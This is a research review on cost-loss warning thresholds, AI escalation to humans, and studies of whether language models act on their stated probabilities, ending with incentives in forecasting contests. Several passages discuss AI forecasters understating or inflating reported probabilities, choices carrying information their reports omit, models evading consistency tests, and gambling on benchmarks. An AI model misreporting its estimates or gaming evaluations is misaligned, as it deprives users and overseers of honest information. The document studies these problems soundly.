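Meteorologists have long used a version of this rule, which *Predictability and economic value* traces to work by Ångström in 1922. Suppose a road authority can treat a road against ice at a cost C, and ice on an untreated road causes a loss L. Treating the road costs C whether or not ice forms. If the probability of ice is p, leaving the road untreated has an expected cost of pL, so the authority should treat it when p is greater than C/L. In *Decisions, decisions…!*, Palmer and Richardson give the example of a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss, which a user should take whenever the forecast probability exceeds 0.1.

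With costs of 1 and 10, the threshold was 0.091 in the table but is 0.1 here because the two formulas define the cost of a miss differently. An authority that leaves an icy road untreated loses L but saves the C it would have spent on treatment, so the miss costs it L − C. Using C as the cost of a false alarm and L − C as the cost of a miss in the first formula gives C/L. This threshold is correct only if treatment prevents the entire loss. If it prevented only half, the threshold would double to 0.2.

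Weather forecasts reach many users with different costs, which is a strong practical reason to publish probabilities. The Australian weather research centre CAWCR explains that each user of a probabilistic forecast can choose the threshold that suits their own cost-loss ratio. At a 12% chance of snow, an airport with a ratio of 0.02 should prepare, but a café with a ratio of 0.30 shouldn't. A service that warned everyone at 10% would warn the café unnecessarily, and at a 5% chance it would fail to warn the airport, which should still prepare.

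### The escalation threshold

In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) derive a similar rule for an AI agent that has produced an answer and must either act on it or pass the decision to a person. If the answer has a chance c of being right, acting on it has an expected cost of (1 − c) × error cost. Passing it on costs the person's labour. The agent should therefore hand over when

c < 1 − labour cost / error cost.

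If an error costs four times as much as the person's time, the agent should hand the person any decision it has less than a 75% chance of getting right.

The rule for handing over a decision uses the system's confidence in its answer, whereas the warning rule uses the probability of the event, so a system can have reason to do one but not the other. Suppose a system should hand over a decision when its confidence is below 75%. If it gives an event a 20% chance and answers "no", its confidence is 80%, so it can keep the decision. But it should still warn someone if a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm. If it instead gives the event a 50% chance, and a false alarm is 10 times as bad as a miss, it should hand over the decision but has no reason to warn anyone.

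The formula treats both kinds of error as equally bad and assumes that the person is never wrong. The person can't be wrong in DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's model, because it defines the right answer as whatever the person would prefer, but someone who reviews an election forecast can be. If the reviewer were wrong 10% of the time, the threshold in the example would fall from 75% to 65%.

A system may also be able to choose between staying silent, asking a person to decide, and sending a warning. Suppose that a false alarm carries a loss of 1, a miss a loss of 10, and asking a person who always chooses correctly a loss of 0.5. The system should stay silent below 5%, ask the person between 5% and 50%, and warn above 50%. Without the person, it should warn from 9.1% upwards. At 30%, the system is therefore correct to ask the person, but an outsider who sees no warning might suspect it of concealing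 its estimate.

### When a reporting gap changes the outcome

Suppose a probe on a model's activations gives an event a probability of 0.20, while the model's reported probability is 0.12. Both are above a warning threshold of 0.091, but only the probe's estimate is above a threshold of 0.15. A gap between the internal estimate and the report changes whether a warning is issued only if the threshold lies between them.

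Accuracy scores give little sign of whether a system has understated its internal estimate. If the correct probability of a flood is 0.20, reporting 0.12 adds only 0.0064 (0.08²) to the expected Brier score, but it can prevent a warning if the threshold for issuing one lies between those two values.

The internal estimate isn't necessarily the better guide to whether to warn. A threshold of 0.15 corresponds to a loss of 3 for a false alarm and 17 for a miss. Warning then has a lower expected loss than silence if the true chance is 0.20 (2.40 against 3.40), but a higher one if it is 0.12 (2.64 against 2.04). A developer who finds that a probe would have triggered more warnings therefore still has to check that the probe is accurate at low probabilities. The probe in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* had an average calibration error of 0.044, nearly as large as the gap between 0.20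 and the 0.15 threshold.

Adjustments to the published number can matter even more for rare disasters. Murphy's forecasting system never submits a probability below 0.02. A user who considers a missed disaster 99 times as bad as a false alarm has a warning threshold of 0.01, so every forecast from the system would lead that user to issue a warning, whatever the model estimated.

Errors in answer confidence affect escalation in the same way. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that a constant overestimate lowers the effective threshold by the same amount. If an agent overestimates its chance of being right by 10 percentage points and escalates below 75%, it will keep decisions when its real chance is as low as 65%. Suppose that using a person's time counts as a loss of 1 and an error as a loss of 4. At a real chance of 70%, keeping the decision has an expected loss of 1.2, which is 0.2 more than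 escalating it.

### What a listener learns

Someone who receives a warning without a number learns only that the forecaster's probability passed some threshold. Even if they know the threshold was 0.091, the probability could be anywhere from there to near certainty. If their own threshold for acting is 0.30, they can't tell whether to act. Usually the forecaster doesn't state the threshold either, so two warnings from different sources may reflect very different probabilities. Silence is even harder to interpret, because it could mean that the probability was low, that the threshold was high, or that nobody considered the event.

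Cynthia Grabo, an intelligence analyst for the US government from 1942 to 1980, wrote a classified textbook on warning in the early 1970s. In the later public edition, *Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002), she observes that officials who receive no positive judgment tend to minimise the danger or assume that they still have time. A lull in the news can also mislead them. The last days before a surprise attack may bring fewer new signs than the weeks before, so a bulletin that covers only new developments can make it seem that the threat has eased.

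Grabo values routine reports even when they conclude there is no threat, because they assure readers that someone has examined the evidence. An AI forecaster that monitors a risk could do the same by reporting "checked today, 3%" instead of sending nothing.

Words are a poor substitute for a numerical probability. The CIA analyst Sherman Kent found that even colleagues who had prepared estimates together understood terms such as "probable" and "unlikely" quite differently. One scale that Grabo reprints puts "improbable" at 10% to 40% and "near impossibility" at 1% to 10%. A forecaster with a warning threshold of 0.091 (9.1%) would have to warn about every event it considered improbable on that scale.

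Grabo argues that a warning's importance depends on the event's consequences as well as its probability. An even chance that a country will finish a road to the border within a year is much less alarming than an even chance that it will attack. In her most extreme example, analysts write that a nuclear attack on the United States "cannot be totally discounted". The phrase gives no probability, but officials would take it as the gravest of warnings, because analysts would not mention the possibility without a reason.

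### Judging a warning by its results

A probability is complete once the forecaster has stated it, but a warning also has to reach someone. The CIA's *Strategic Warning*, a memorandum on the agency's practice, includes "effective communication to policy officials" in its definition. Davis (2003), a scholar at the CIA's Sherman Kent Center, argues that warning aims to limit damage and that accurate prediction is only a means to that end.

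Warning and accurate forecasting can conflict when a warning succeeds. If officials act in time to prevent an attack, Grabo notes, some people will say that there was never a threat. A 70% forecast of the attack would then receive a Brier penalty of 0.49, compared with 0.25 for a 50% forecast, even if the warning had prevented a war. A forecaster can avoid part of this problem by giving the probability that the event will happen if nobody responds. But once somebody responds, there is no outcome to check that probability against.

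### When the forecaster does not know the costs

Yamin and colleagues built test cases in which a model has to identify a missing cost. In one, a 27-year-old student has failed every course in two semesters, and the model must choose whether to offer academic support. In the complete version, unnecessary support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000, so the model should offer support if the probability of dropout is above 0.091. In the incomplete version, the researchers replaced the cost of unnecessary support with the irrelevant detail that support takes about 45 minutes to arrange. The correct response to this version is to give a probability, name the missing cost and make no decision.

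Without that cost, the threshold could be almost anything. It would be 0.091 if unnecessary support cost 100, but 0.90 if it cost 9,000. A model that chose a threshold anyway would have to make up a cost, and the user might mistake that made-up cost for a judgment about the student. A forecaster can still help by calculating the break-even cost. If it puts the chance of dropping out at 70%, support is worth offering as long as unnecessary support costs less than about 2,333.

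The six small open models in the study correctly identified which costs were missing, if any, in 11% to 43% of cases when they gave only a short answer. After training on such cases, they did so in 85% to 99.7%. This suggests that small models can learn to recognise missing costs, but Yamin and colleagues did not test larger ones.

### Who should set the threshold?

The usual advice in meteorology is to separate giving a probability from deciding whether to warn. In the University of Utah's lecture notes for forecasting students, *Meteorology 5540 Mini-Lecture 8*, the client determines the cost-loss ratio and the forecaster supplies accurate probabilities. Davis likewise leaves decisions about action to policymakers, though he wants analysts to identify and evaluate the options.

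Reporting the probability separately from the warning also makes disagreements about values visible. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) proposes warning levels for AI systems that escape human control. It states that even a 5% probability of the worst case should compel decision-makers to treat the risk as a security priority. Under the warning formula, a 5% threshold means that a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio may well be too low for a catastrophe, but the paper's summary doesn't state how bad each error would be, so a reader can't tell whether to dispute the probability or the judgment about what is at stake.

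A forecaster that privately decides how worried people should be may also start to adjust the probabilities it reports. Suppose it estimates 12% but reports 40% because missing the event would be terrible. A user whose threshold for acting is 9.1% would have acted anyway, but one whose threshold is 30% will now act when they shouldn't. The reported number now serves as a warning, and nobody can recover the original estimate from it.

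The main reply is that a probability alone may not persuade anyone to act. Grabo reports that policymakers trusted estimates less than other kinds of intelligence, partly because they thought they could speculate as well themselves. In September 1962, before the Cuban missile crisis, US intelligence judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put strategic missiles in Cuba. Grabo doubts that a better estimate would have changed much, arguing that even if it had called the move nearly certain, President Kennedy could not have confronted the Soviet Union without proof.

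Her example also shows why one threshold is rarely enough. A later study applied Bayes' rule to the evidence available in mid-September and put the odds at more than 3 to 1 against the missiles, or somewhat under 25%. That fits the official judgment of "unlikely", and it is far too low to justify a confrontation, but it could have justified smaller steps, such as collecting more intelligence. Grabo thinks officials are most receptive to early, uncertain warnings when they can respond with such steps, at little risk or expense.

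Explicit warnings have often failed too. Davis concludes from the public record that officials received and believed strategic warnings before the attacks of 11 September 2001, but didn't take protective measures that matched the threat. He acknowledges the risk of hindsight bias, and his long association with the CIA gives him a reason to defend its analysts. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* cites similar cases from the Korean War, the Tet Offensive in Vietnam and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, in which presidents and defence leaders were pursuing policies that conflicted with the warnings. None of these cases compares a warning with a probability, so they can't show which is more persuasive.

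The consequences for the listener may matter more than the format of the message. According to The Cipher Brief's *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails*, an official who acts on a false warning suffers visible personal consequences, while the blame for ignoring a true one is spread across the institution. Suppose a false alarm does the country 1 unit of harm and a miss does 10, but these harms are reversed for the official. The official will then wait for a probability of 91%, when the country needs action at 9%. Lowering the forecaster's threshold for raising a warning would not solve this, and the extra false alarms could make the official even less willing to listen.

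Davis proposes involving the officials responsible for protective measures in every step of the analysis, starting with the choice of which threats to study. Users of AI forecasters could similarly agree on costs and a threshold before any alarm. The warehouse manager, for example, could ask for a call whenever the chance of a flood exceeds 9%, and the message could include both the 12% forecast and the 9% threshold.

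## Do AI systems act and escalate as their own probabilities require?

Small language models often act against their own probabilities, while the strongest models mostly follow theirs, at least when the prompt states the costs. Most of the evidence comes from medical, financial and artificial problems. Only one of the main experiments used questions from a forecasting platform, and it tested models that are now old.

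A choice depends on both a probability and a threshold for acting, so a single choice rarely reveals either. Most researchers state how bad each outcome is, which fixes the threshold. Others work backwards from the choices. According to Yamin and colleagues, *High-stakes decisions with language models*, an August 2026 study of emergency triage, infers from models' choices how heavily they weigh each kind of error.

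### Choices that contradict the stated probability

Yamin and colleagues tested six open models with 2 to 12 billion parameters on 200 short cases, which they wrote from 20 public datasets on subjects such as finance, medicine and equipment failure. Each model first estimated the chance of an event five times from the evidence alone, and the researchers averaged its answers. In a new conversation, the model saw the same evidence along with two possible actions and their costs, and gave a probability and a choice together. The researchers used five pairs of costs and described each pair in eight ways, for example as an insurance purchase or a bet.

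When the models answered without written reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their choices contradicted the probability they gave in the same response. The worst results were no better than choosing at random, which would contradict the probability half the time. Larger models did barely better than smaller ones. With written reasoning, the contradiction rate fell to between 5% and 8% for the three most consistent models, but it was still 15% to 50% for the others.

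The stated probability also moved once the prompt included a decision. Some movement would occur anyway, because a model's answers vary from run to run. Yamin and colleagues estimated the average difference that this variation alone would produce as

floor = √(2/π) × √(σ_d² + σ_e²/5).

Here σ_d is the standard deviation of the probabilities a model gives alongside a decision, and σ_e is the standard deviation of those it gives from the evidence alone. The 5 is the number of answers averaged to produce the reference estimate. If both standard deviations were 0.10, the floor would be 0.087, and an observed difference of 0.20 would leave an excess of √(0.20² − 0.087²), or 0.18. The actual excess was between 0.16 and 0.24 when the models answered without written reasoning.

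A shift of 0.20 could take a forecast from 12% to 32%, past the threshold of a user who acts at 30%. But the measure ignores direction, so it doesn't show whether heavy penalties for misses made the models raise their probabilities. The second prompt also described actions and asked for a choice, and either could have changed the number even if the penalties had no effect. The shift is also weak evidence of concealment, because the penalties depended on the model's action and nothing rewarded or penalised the probability it reported.

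### When models hand decisions to a person

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju studied escalation without asking models for probabilities. Eight models predicted outcomes from records of human decisions, such as whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, and which of two films a viewer would prefer. Other cases came from Wikipedia comments that people had rated for toxicity and from moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. After each prediction, the model saw its own answer and chose whether to implement it or escalate to a person.

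To find each model's threshold, the researchers gave the model a hint of known accuracy, for example that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. They fitted a straight line to the escalation rates at different levels of accuracy and took the threshold to be the accuracy at which the line crossed 50%. The threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, although both come from OpenAI. It was over 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, so the fitted line implies they would usually escalate even if the hint were 100% accurate. Neither size nor architecture predicted the threshold.

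These prompts gave no costs, so none of the thresholds is wrong in itself. By the escalation formula, a 53% threshold suits a task where an error costs about 2.1 times as much as the person's time, and a 91% threshold suits one where it costs about 11 times as much. A company that replaced one model with the other would therefore change how it weighs errors against people's time, perhaps without noticing.

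The researchers then removed the hints to infer each model's estimate of its own accuracy. For example, if a model escalated 30% of loan decisions without a hint, and had also escalated 30% when the hint was 85% accurate, its "self-estimated accuracy" was 85%. The researchers based this estimate only on the models' choices, without reading their activations or asking for their confidence. It was higher than actual accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and case type. The models' average estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while their average actual accuracy ranged only from 75% to 80%.

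Averages can hide large errors in both directions. GPT-5-mini's average self-estimate was 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%. But its self-estimate was 38 percentage points too low for one type of loan application and 27 points too high for one type of Wikipedia comment.

The method assumes that a model acts on its own estimate of its accuracy just as it acts on an accuracy stated in the prompt. If the absence of a hint made a model less cautious, it would look overconfident even if its internal estimate were right. The inferred estimate is also imprecise where escalation rates change little with accuracy, because a small difference in the rate then implies a large difference in the estimate. Several models' escalation rates did not fall steadily as the stated accuracy rose. It is safer to conclude only that the models usually escalated less often without a hint than when one told them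 how accurate they were likely to be.

In a further test, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told two models that a wrong answer is four times as bad as escalating. A model should then escalate when it estimates less than a 75% chance that its answer is right. The table shows how often the models made the right choice by that standard.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
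| Costs only | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning only | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

According to the paper's introduction, cost information alone has no effect, but it improved GPT-5-mini's score by 11.1 points. Qwen3.5-9B needed both the costs and the reasoning. The first row is a weak baseline, because a model that doesn't know the costs can only guess the threshold. In the last row, the models had the hint's accuracy, the cost ratio and time to reason, yet GPT-5-mini chose wrongly about one time in eight and Qwen3.5-9B about one time in five.

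Other studies found that models fail to act on useful confidence estimates. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models kept answering even when wrong answers carried heavy penalties. They would have lost much less by applying the best abstention rule to their own stated confidence. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* reports that every model tested was overconfident about its own success, and that several leading models became more overconfident as they progressed through multi-step tasks. Forecasting agents also work in many steps, so their early and late judgments about whether to escalate could differ even without new evidence.

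### Bets on forecasting questions

*Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) reports the test closest to forecasting. The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on Metaculus questions that had opened after the training data of all seven ended. For each question, the researchers obtained the model's probability, either by asking for a number or from the token probabilities of "T" and "F". They then showed the model the market's probability and let it bet up to $100.

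If a model's probability p is higher than the market price m, it should bet on "yes". To maximise its expected money it should stake everything, and to maximise the expected logarithm of its money it should stake the fraction

(p − m) / (1 − m).

A model that gives an event a 70% chance when the price is 60 cents should therefore stake 25% of its capital, or $25, under the second goal. In a warm-up with a fair coin, six of the seven models always bet on the right side. GPT-4o and the two Gemini models also bet the right amount every time.

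The Metaculus bets were much worse. At most 79% of any model's bets were on the side its own probability favoured, and the GPT models bet on the opposite side more than half the time. When the goal was to maximise the logarithm of money, most models' bets were further from the right amount than a bet of zero.

A model might reasonably revise its estimate after seeing the price, which could explain some of the bets of the wrong size. Such revisions explain fewer of the bets on the wrong side, because a model that moves part of the way from 70% towards a price of 60 cents should still bet on "yes".

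Another possible explanation is that the models bet on the outcome they considered more likely and ignored the price, even though the price can make the less likely outcome the better bet. The coin warm-up could not reveal this mistake because neither side of a fair coin is more likely. Pal and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The models also answered trivia questions, with a search tool to use when unsure. They searched somewhat more often when their confidence was low, but for some combinations of model and confidence measure, confidence and searching were almost unrelated. In a third experiment, a user told the model that its answer was wrong. Models generally defended confident answers more often than doubtful ones, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did so most consistently.

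Pal and colleagues conclude that good calibration does not ensure consistent action. The average rank correlation between calibration and consistency was only 0.17, compared with 0.51 between consistency and task performance. But with seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so the experiment could easily have missed a real relationship between calibration and consistency. It does show that some well-calibrated models act inconsistently.

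### Stronger models are more consistent

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, define a model's belief as a single number that explains its answers to many different prompts. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might have kidney disease, players in the deduction game Werewolf, and social science experiments whose results the model had to predict. For each case, they asked for one numerical probability, two rougher ratings of likelihood and 13 decisions. They then fitted a hidden value z between 0 and 1, using

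log-odds of acting = α + β × log-odds of z

for each decision, with β above zero so that a higher belief always makes the action more likely. If a model had no consistent belief about a case, no value of z would predict its answers well.

For the most capable models, a value of z inferred from some answers predicted the other answers well, ranking pairs of cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the best models, the stated probability alone achieved over 90% of z's predictive performance.

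That figure is a share of the improvement over chance, which ranks 50% of pairs correctly. For example, if z, inferred from all the other answers, ranks 90% of pairs correctly and the stated probability alone ranks 87%, the share is 0.37/0.40, or 92.5%. In weak models, the stated probability recovered a far smaller share, and z itself predicted the answers less well.

Stated probabilities can rank cases perfectly and still be too low, so Smolin and Wilder also estimated the value of z at which each model switched from one action to the other. Because they had tied the scale of z to the stated probabilities, the switching point can reveal understatement. For example, if a model habitually stated 10% when it estimated 20%, and the prompt told it to act at 20% or above, it would start acting on cases for which it had stated 10%. The strongest of the three models they show, GPT-5.6 Terra, switched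 close to the instructed thresholds. Its stated probabilities therefore seem to match the ones it acted on, although a model that distorted its numbers and its choices in the same way would also pass this test.

Weaker models, such as Gemma 3 4B, followed the instructed thresholds less closely. They also responded differently to equivalent descriptions of a decision, and often required a higher probability before acting when the prompt called the action a bet. This may partly explain why Pal and colleagues, whose Metaculus test consisted of bets, found so much inconsistency.

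*Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares models' stated and revealed beliefs on artificial data with known probabilities. The researchers asked each model for a probability, then separately asked it to make decisions whose penalties made acting worthwhile only above a threshold probability, which they varied from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. A model that acts at every threshold up to 0.6 and declines from 0.7 upwards reveals a belief between 0.6 and 0.7.

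With medium reasoning effort, GPT-5.5 always had a single switching point, and the beliefs revealed by its choices stayed close to its stated beliefs. Without reasoning, it had a single switching point in only 82% to 90% of cases, and its revealed and stated beliefs were further apart. Qwen 3.6 without reasoning had a single switching point in 45% to 71% of cases. When a model switches back and forth, no single belief can be inferred from its choices, so the comparison of revealed and stated beliefs leaves out the most inconsistent cases and makes weak models look better than they are.

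Sun and colleagues also gave GPT-5.5 the probability directly, so that it only had to choose an action. With reasoning, it chose reliably, but without reasoning, 10% to 13% of its choices were still wrong. At least some contradictions between a model's reported probability and its action are therefore failures to weigh the consequences of each action, and explaining them doesn't require a second, hidden estimate.

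### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from differences in the models and how much they reasoned. Small models that answered immediately had the highest error rates, while large recent models, often with reasoning, had the best results. The task also matters, because a model given a threshold of 20% has little to work out, whereas a bet requires it to compare its own probability with a price.

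Studies also differ in where they measure a model's belief. Smolin and Wilder had two models write several independent pieces of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each piece. About half of the variation in the probabilities came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. A model could therefore state 40% in one conversation, reason its way to 25% in another, and correctly decline to act in the second if the threshold for acting was 30%. A researcher who compared the 40% with that decision would record a contradiction, even though the model was consistent within each conversation.

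This can explain part of the inconsistency that Pal and colleagues found, because they obtained the probability and the bet separately. It cannot explain the contradictions Yamin and colleagues found within single responses.

Models may also use their own judgment of how bad each kind of error is. Sun and colleagues report that an earlier study, *Can revealed preferences clarify LLM alignment and steering?*, found that models tend to revert to their own preferences instead of adopting the ones a user specifies. Such a model would contradict its stated probability at the user's threshold for acting, even though its actions follow that probability at a different threshold.

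### Choices that contain extra information

A stated probability can be consistent with most of a model's choices and still omit information the model used. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, February 2026) presents a test for this that doesn't require assuming how bad each kind of error is. If the probability reflects all the model's information about an outcome, the model's choices should not help predict the outcome once the probability is known. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease but diagnoses it in only 20. If 15 of those 20 turn out to have it, the diagnoses contained information that the 30% did not.

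The researchers applied the test to four medical tasks in which models could diagnose a condition, rule it out or defer. In all 16 combinations of task and model setting, the models' choices contained information that their probabilities did not. Correcting the probabilities against known outcomes did not remove this difference, so poor calibration alone did not explain it.

The effect was usually small for the stronger models. Adding the choice reduced the error in predicting the outcome by about 5% on average for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort, 6% for GPT-5 with minimal effort and 5% for DeepSeek-R1. The 95% intervals for the last two averages included zero. The reduction was 15% for Llama 4 Scout, a weaker model.

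A model's choices can contain information missing from its reported probability even if the model withheld nothing. The researchers obtained the probability and the choice in separate conversations, and a model's estimate can vary between them. Two noisy estimates for the same patient usually predict better than one, so an honest model with an unstable estimate could also fail the test. Rounding the reported probability to the nearest 10% would also lose information. The researchers say that passing the test would not rule out deliberate misreporting, since a sufficiently sophisticated model could keep its reports and actions consistent.

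### Training models to act on their probabilities

Fine-tuning can teach a model to apply a threshold without teaching it to estimate a probability. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju used worked answers to train Qwen3.5-9B to take the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and escalate if the result was above 1. With an accuracy of 91% and a cost ratio of 4, the result is 0.09 × 4 = 0.36, so the model should make the decision itself. The trained model chose correctly in almost every test, including tests on films, which the researchers had kept out of the training.

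When the researchers removed the hint about the model's accuracy, the model made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%. At a cost ratio of 4, it then chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time. An AI forecaster has no such hint for a new event, so this kind of training would help only if its own confidence were already reliable.

Yamin and colleagues trained models on answers that combined each model's own average probability estimate from the evidence alone with the action that estimate required. They did not train on real outcomes, so the training could make a model consistent without making it more accurate. After training with written reasoning, three of the six models gave contradictory answers in fewer than 2% of cases when the prompt described the costs in a way used in training. When the prompt described them in a new way, three models did worse than they had with ordinary reasoning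 prompts before training. Training on short answers reduced the excess movement in stated probabilities to between 0.02 and 0.12.

Recognising missing costs conflicted with making good decisions. After short-answer training on both tasks, the models recognised missing costs well, as described earlier, but still chose wrongly in 12% to 27% of cases where the prompt gave all the costs. Yamin and colleagues therefore combined two trained versions of each model. The first checks whether the prompt gives all the costs and, if it does, passes the case to the second, which decides. For five of the six models, this combination handled 88% to 99% of cases correctly, compared with at most 30% for untrained models giving short answers.

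Sun and colleagues used reinforcement learning to compare rewarding AI models for their probabilities with rewarding them for their decisions. In one task, the models used weather descriptions to decide whether to issue hail warnings, and an expert-designed model of the weather supplied the correct probabilities. The researchers split each AI model's loss into a part due to inaccurate probabilities and a part due to choices that did not fit those probabilities.

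Suppose the correct chance of hail is 40%, the model states 10%, a false alarm carries a loss of 2 and a miss carries a loss of 8. The expected loss is 1.2 for warning and 3.2 for staying silent. Warning is the better choice when the chance of hail is above 20%, so the stated 10% implies silence, which raises the expected loss by 2.0. Dividing this increase by 8, the largest possible loss, gives 0.25 as the loss due to the inaccurate probability. If the model warns anyway, the mismatch between its choice and its stated probability cancels that loss.

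The table shows how training changed these losses for Qwen3-8B. Negative numbers are improvements. In the last column, the model's context included its own stated probability when it decided.

| What the training rewarded | Loss due to inaccurate probabilities | Total loss, separate conversations | Total loss, same conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate probabilities | −0.125 | −0.024 | −0.111 |
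| Good decisions | −0.020 | −0.184 | −0.032 |
| Both, on separate examples | −0.136 | −0.159 | −0.123 |
| An accurate probability, then a decision that fits it | −0.136 | −0.008 | −0.122 |

Rewarding accurate probabilities greatly improved the model's stated probabilities, but its warnings hardly improved unless it had access to the stated probability when deciding whether to warn. Rewarding good decisions made the warnings much better but left the probabilities poor, and the share of warnings that fitted the stated probability fell by about 12 percentage points.

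An institution that trained a forecaster only on the quality of its alarms could thus get a system whose alarms are better than its forecasts. If the system warned about an event but put its chance at 10%, an auditor might suspect it of understating its estimate. The hail experiment shows how ordinary training could produce this gap without any reward for hiding an estimate. Rewarding alarms and forecasts on separate examples worked well in either format, and the researchers found broadly similar patterns with a second model, Llama 3.1 8B.

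### Internal confidence and the choice to abstain

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* tested whether changing a model's activations would change its choices. Four models answered 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions, then saw the questions again with an option to abstain. For one model, Gemma 3 27B, the researchers found the direction in which its activations differed between 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence cases. Adding this direction to the activations on other questions made the model abstain less, and subtracting it made the model abstain more.

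The study's design makes this result less surprising. The researchers ranked cases by the model's confidence in its best answer minus its confidence in the abstain option, so the direction partly represents a preference for answering over abstaining. Adding it should therefore reduce abstention whether or not the model uses a general estimate of being right. Their follow-up analysis found that the effect worked mainly by moving confidence from the abstain option to the answers, which is consistent with both possibilities.

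The study that linked stated confidence to abstention also found that the activations just before the answer contained more information about confidence than either the stated confidence or the token probabilities. This agrees with the evidence that probes can sometimes find information missing from stated confidence.

In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer a question, state their confidence, and then decide whether to give the answer to a user or abstain. Stated confidence was more closely related to that decision than to whether the answer was right. A forecaster with the same tendency could escalate exactly as its stated confidence required and still keep many decisions that it should hand over.

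The table compares what the main studies measured. It includes the probe study of forecasting models, in which the models were not asked to make decisions.

| Study | Activations | Stated probability or confidence | Decision | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* | Yes | Yes | None | News events |
| Pal and colleagues, main test | No | Yes | Bet | Metaculus questions |
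| DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju | No | No | Escalate or implement | Recorded human decisions |
| Yamin and colleagues, February 2026 | No | Yes | Diagnose, rule out or defer | Medical cases |
| Yamin and colleagues, October 2026 | No | Yes | Act or hold | Cases from 20 datasets |
| Smolin and Wilder | No | Yes | 13 decisions per case | Kidney disease, Werewolf, experiments |
| Sun and colleagues | No | Yes | Act or hold | Artificial data, hail, clinical notes |
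| *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* | Yes | Yes | Answer or abstain | Factual questions |

None of these studies measures activations, stated probabilities and escalation together on forecasting questions. If a probe read 20% from a forecaster's activations while the forecaster reported 12%, the existing experiments are not enough to predict which number its decision to escalate would follow.

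## How do scores, contests and reliability ratings change what is reported?

A proper scoring rule rewards honest reports only if the forecaster is aiming for the best expected score. It may instead be aiming for first place in a contest or a good reliability rating. An AI forecaster could respond to such a goal if its prompt described one or if its training had rewarded similar behaviour. Even if the system doesn't respond to such a goal, developers can produce the same effect by testing many versions and keeping the one that ranks highest.

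### A prize for first place

Most forecasting competitions add up each entrant's scores and give the prize to whoever has the best total. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2025) analyses what entrants should report if they care only about winning. Its simplest case has two forecasters and one event.

Suppose an event has a chance of either 20% or 80%, and both are equally likely. One forecaster knows the chance is 20%. The other doesn't know which is correct, so its honest estimate is 50%. If both report honestly, the informed forecaster wins whenever the event doesn't happen, which is 80% of the time.

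The uninformed forecaster can raise its chance of winning from 20% to 50% by reporting 0% or 100% at random. Against an honest report of 20%, a report of 0% wins whenever the event doesn't happen, and a report of 100% wins whenever it does. The informed forecaster should respond by reporting 0%. It then ties if its opponent also reports 0% and wins 80% of the time if its opponent reports 100%, so it wins 65% of the time overall. Neither can now improve its chances by changing its report.

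When a contest gives a prize only for first place, a forecaster who believes 20% may report 0%, and one who has no idea may report a certain "yes" or "no". Both reports have a worse expected Brier score than honest ones, but a forecaster who would lose with an honest report has nothing to lose by gambling on an extreme one.

The same thing happens late in a longer contest. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) describes a trailing forecaster who believes two outcomes have chances of 55% and 45%, but reports 100% and 0% in the hope of catching up. To prevent this, it proposes collecting all the forecasts before the first event, so that nobody knows who is ahead.

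A forecaster who is far ahead has the opposite incentive, to report more moderate probabilities. Suppose one entrant in a ten-event contest knows that each event has a 90% chance of happening, and its only opponent reports 50% every time. If the leader honestly reports 90%, it wins if at most two events fail to happen and ties if three do. If it reports 70%, it wins with up to three such failures and ties at four. With ties split evenly, reporting 70% raises its chance of winning from about 96% to 99% because it reduces the risk of a very bad total, although its expected Brier score worsens from 0.09 to 0.13.

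Monroe and colleagues prove that when one forecaster is much better informed than the rest, honesty is not the best policy in a contest, however many events there are. Many people in the field had assumed that enough events would make it so. The paper also shows that two forecasters will report almost honestly if each is quite uncertain about how the other will score and neither is a clear favourite. With three or more good forecasters, Monroe and colleagues expect exaggeration to return, because each forecaster has to beat the best of the others. They haven't proved this, but some human winners have said that they exaggerated, which is consistent with it.

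### Gambling on a benchmark

Forecasts about the same year often depend on the same few events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that has to forecast US politics in 2025 before it knows who will win the 2024 presidential election. An honest system would average over both possible results. A system could instead assume one winner and answer every question accordingly. If the guess is right, nearly all of its answers improve, and it may top the benchmark.

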